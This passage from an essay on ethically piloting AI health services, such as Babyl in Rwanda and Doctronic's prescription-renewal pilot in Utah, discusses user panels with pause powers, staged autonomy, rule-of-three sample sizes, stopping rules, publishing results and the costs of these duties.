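Thousands of payments for patients' records could together buy things that no single patient could, even if one person's records seem worth too little to bother with. At $12 a record, the price in the earlier example, a patient would earn only enough for three renewals. Users may have good ideas about how to spend the combined money.

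### A say in design and in stopping

*Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* asked 192 people about Babyl, including former users, people who had never used it, and health workers. Every participant over 50 needed help from one of Babyl's agents, but five of the 12 health centres in the study had no agent. People asked for an agent at every centre, care for diabetes and high blood pressure, and a way to share phones. Most of this would have been easy to learn before the launch. The interviews ended in January 2023, about eight months before Babyl closed.

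Users should have a say partly because they know such things, and partly because they bear the risk. Even the doctors on the Utah Medical Licensing Board had little say in the Doctronic pilot. Doctors also represent patients imperfectly, since AI may eventually take some of the doctors' work. Patients can complain to the state, but only after others have designed the service.

It isn't obvious who should speak for first users. People with time to sit on a panel are often better off than the rest, and a panel with a permanent veto could deny the service to patients who want it. The panel could instead have the more limited power to pause the service for 30 days while someone independent investigates, which would give users influence without letting a few of them decide for everyone.

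### How many cases are enough?

A panel can't stop a dangerous service if nobody notices the danger. Developers can make danger less likely to go unnoticed by increasing the AI's autonomy in stages, much as Doctronic does in Utah. Humans might review every decision at first and later only a sample. After that, the AI might act alone while staff follow up with patients and investigate complaints.

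How long each stage should last depends on how rare a harm you want to rule out. If *n* independent cases pass without serious harm, you can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious harm is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the AI causes serious harm with probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

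| Cases with no serious harm | Rates this rules out |
|---|---|
| 250 | Above about 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | Above about 1 in 420 |
| 3,000 | Above about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above about 1 in 10,000 |

Doctronic's first two phases cover 250 and 1,000 patients. If each patient has one renewal and none is seriously harmed, the results still couldn't rule out a serious harm rate of 1 in 420, or about 12 in every 5,000 renewals. If one serious harm occurs, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of renewals, so the company would need about 4,700 renewals instead of 3,000 to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

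Clean cases are hard to count. While a doctor reviews everything, she prevents most of the harm, so the company has to count the AI's dangerous recommendations rather than injured patients. Once she stops reviewing everything, a case can be counted as clean only if somebody finds out what happened to the patient. If 60% of patients don't answer a follow-up call, as in the first Penda study, the company needs 7,500 patients to get 3,000 answers, and those who don't answer may include the sickest. Even if all 3,000 cases are clean, the AI may still be dangerous for one group. If 100 of those patients are homeless, their clean record rules out only rates of harm above 3%. The company may also have to start the count again after a major software update.

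Reviewing a random sample is a weak way to catch rare errors. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 decisions a month, five of them dangerous, and doctors check 10%. Every two months, they will catch on average one of the ten dangerous decisions the AI makes in that time. It is better to concentrate the reviews on the riskiest drugs and on the patients least able to complain.

The developer should also fix a stopping rule before the launch. Suppose everyone agrees that a serious harm in 1 case in 10,000 is acceptable and 1 in 1,000 is not. The developer plans 3,000 cases and could stop after either the first or the second serious harm:

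| Rule | Chance of stopping an acceptable service | Chance of stopping an unacceptable one |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after one serious harm | 26% | 95% |
| Stop after two | 4% | 80% |

For people with other doctors, the stricter rule is probably better, since they lose little if the service stops. People with few alternatives lose their care if it stops needlessly, so they might reasonably prefer the looser rule. The acceptable rate of harm also depends on what would happen to patients without the service. If 1 in 200 would come to serious harm without it, an AI that harms 1 in 1,000 could still be a great improvement. First users and the developer should make these choices together before anyone is hurt, because afterward a company with money at stake will find it easy to justify not counting the case.

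### Publishing what happened

The knowledge gained from first users helps justify the risk to them, but nobody else can use that knowledge if the company keeps it secret. Utah promised to publish findings on safety, cost and whether patients keep taking their medicine, and it has released early results.

Publishing results late can also waste them. The actors in Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues' study made their last calls to Babyl in February 2023, but the results appeared in August 2025, almost two years after the service closed. They might have helped if Byamukama could have shown them to investors in the summer of 2023, although ICTworks concludes that evidence of impact doesn't guarantee that a service will survive.

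Companies object that publishing errors makes an honest developer look worse than a secretive one. Voluntary publication does create this problem, and some companies might respond by looking less hard for errors. Regulators can reduce the problem by requiring every company to publish the same figures, including how many patients it followed up.

### Would these duties keep services away?

All of this costs money, and a company that finds it too expensive may not serve poor patients. If a doctor spends five minutes on each of 3,000 reviews, at $150 an hour, and each review also requires a $5 follow-up call, the total is $52,500. Spread over 100,000 patients, that is about 53 cents each, but a charity that expects only 5,000 patients would have to spend $10.50 on each. The objection is therefore much stronger for small services than for large companies.

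Small services can share the cost. If Horizon 1000 repeated this test ten times, in different languages and kinds of clinic, it would spend $525,000, which is about 1% of its budget, or $525 for each of its 1,000 clinics.

If money is still short, some duties are easier to relax than others. Giving notice of a closure, fixing a stopping rule and publishing results cost little, so there is rarely a good excuse to skip them. A large reserve is expensive, and a charity could reasonably do without one if it doesn't displace patients' other care and tells them from the start that its funding lasts a year. Compensation should be among the last duties to be relaxed, because refusing to pay for an injury only shifts the cost to the patient, who is usually the person least able to pay it.
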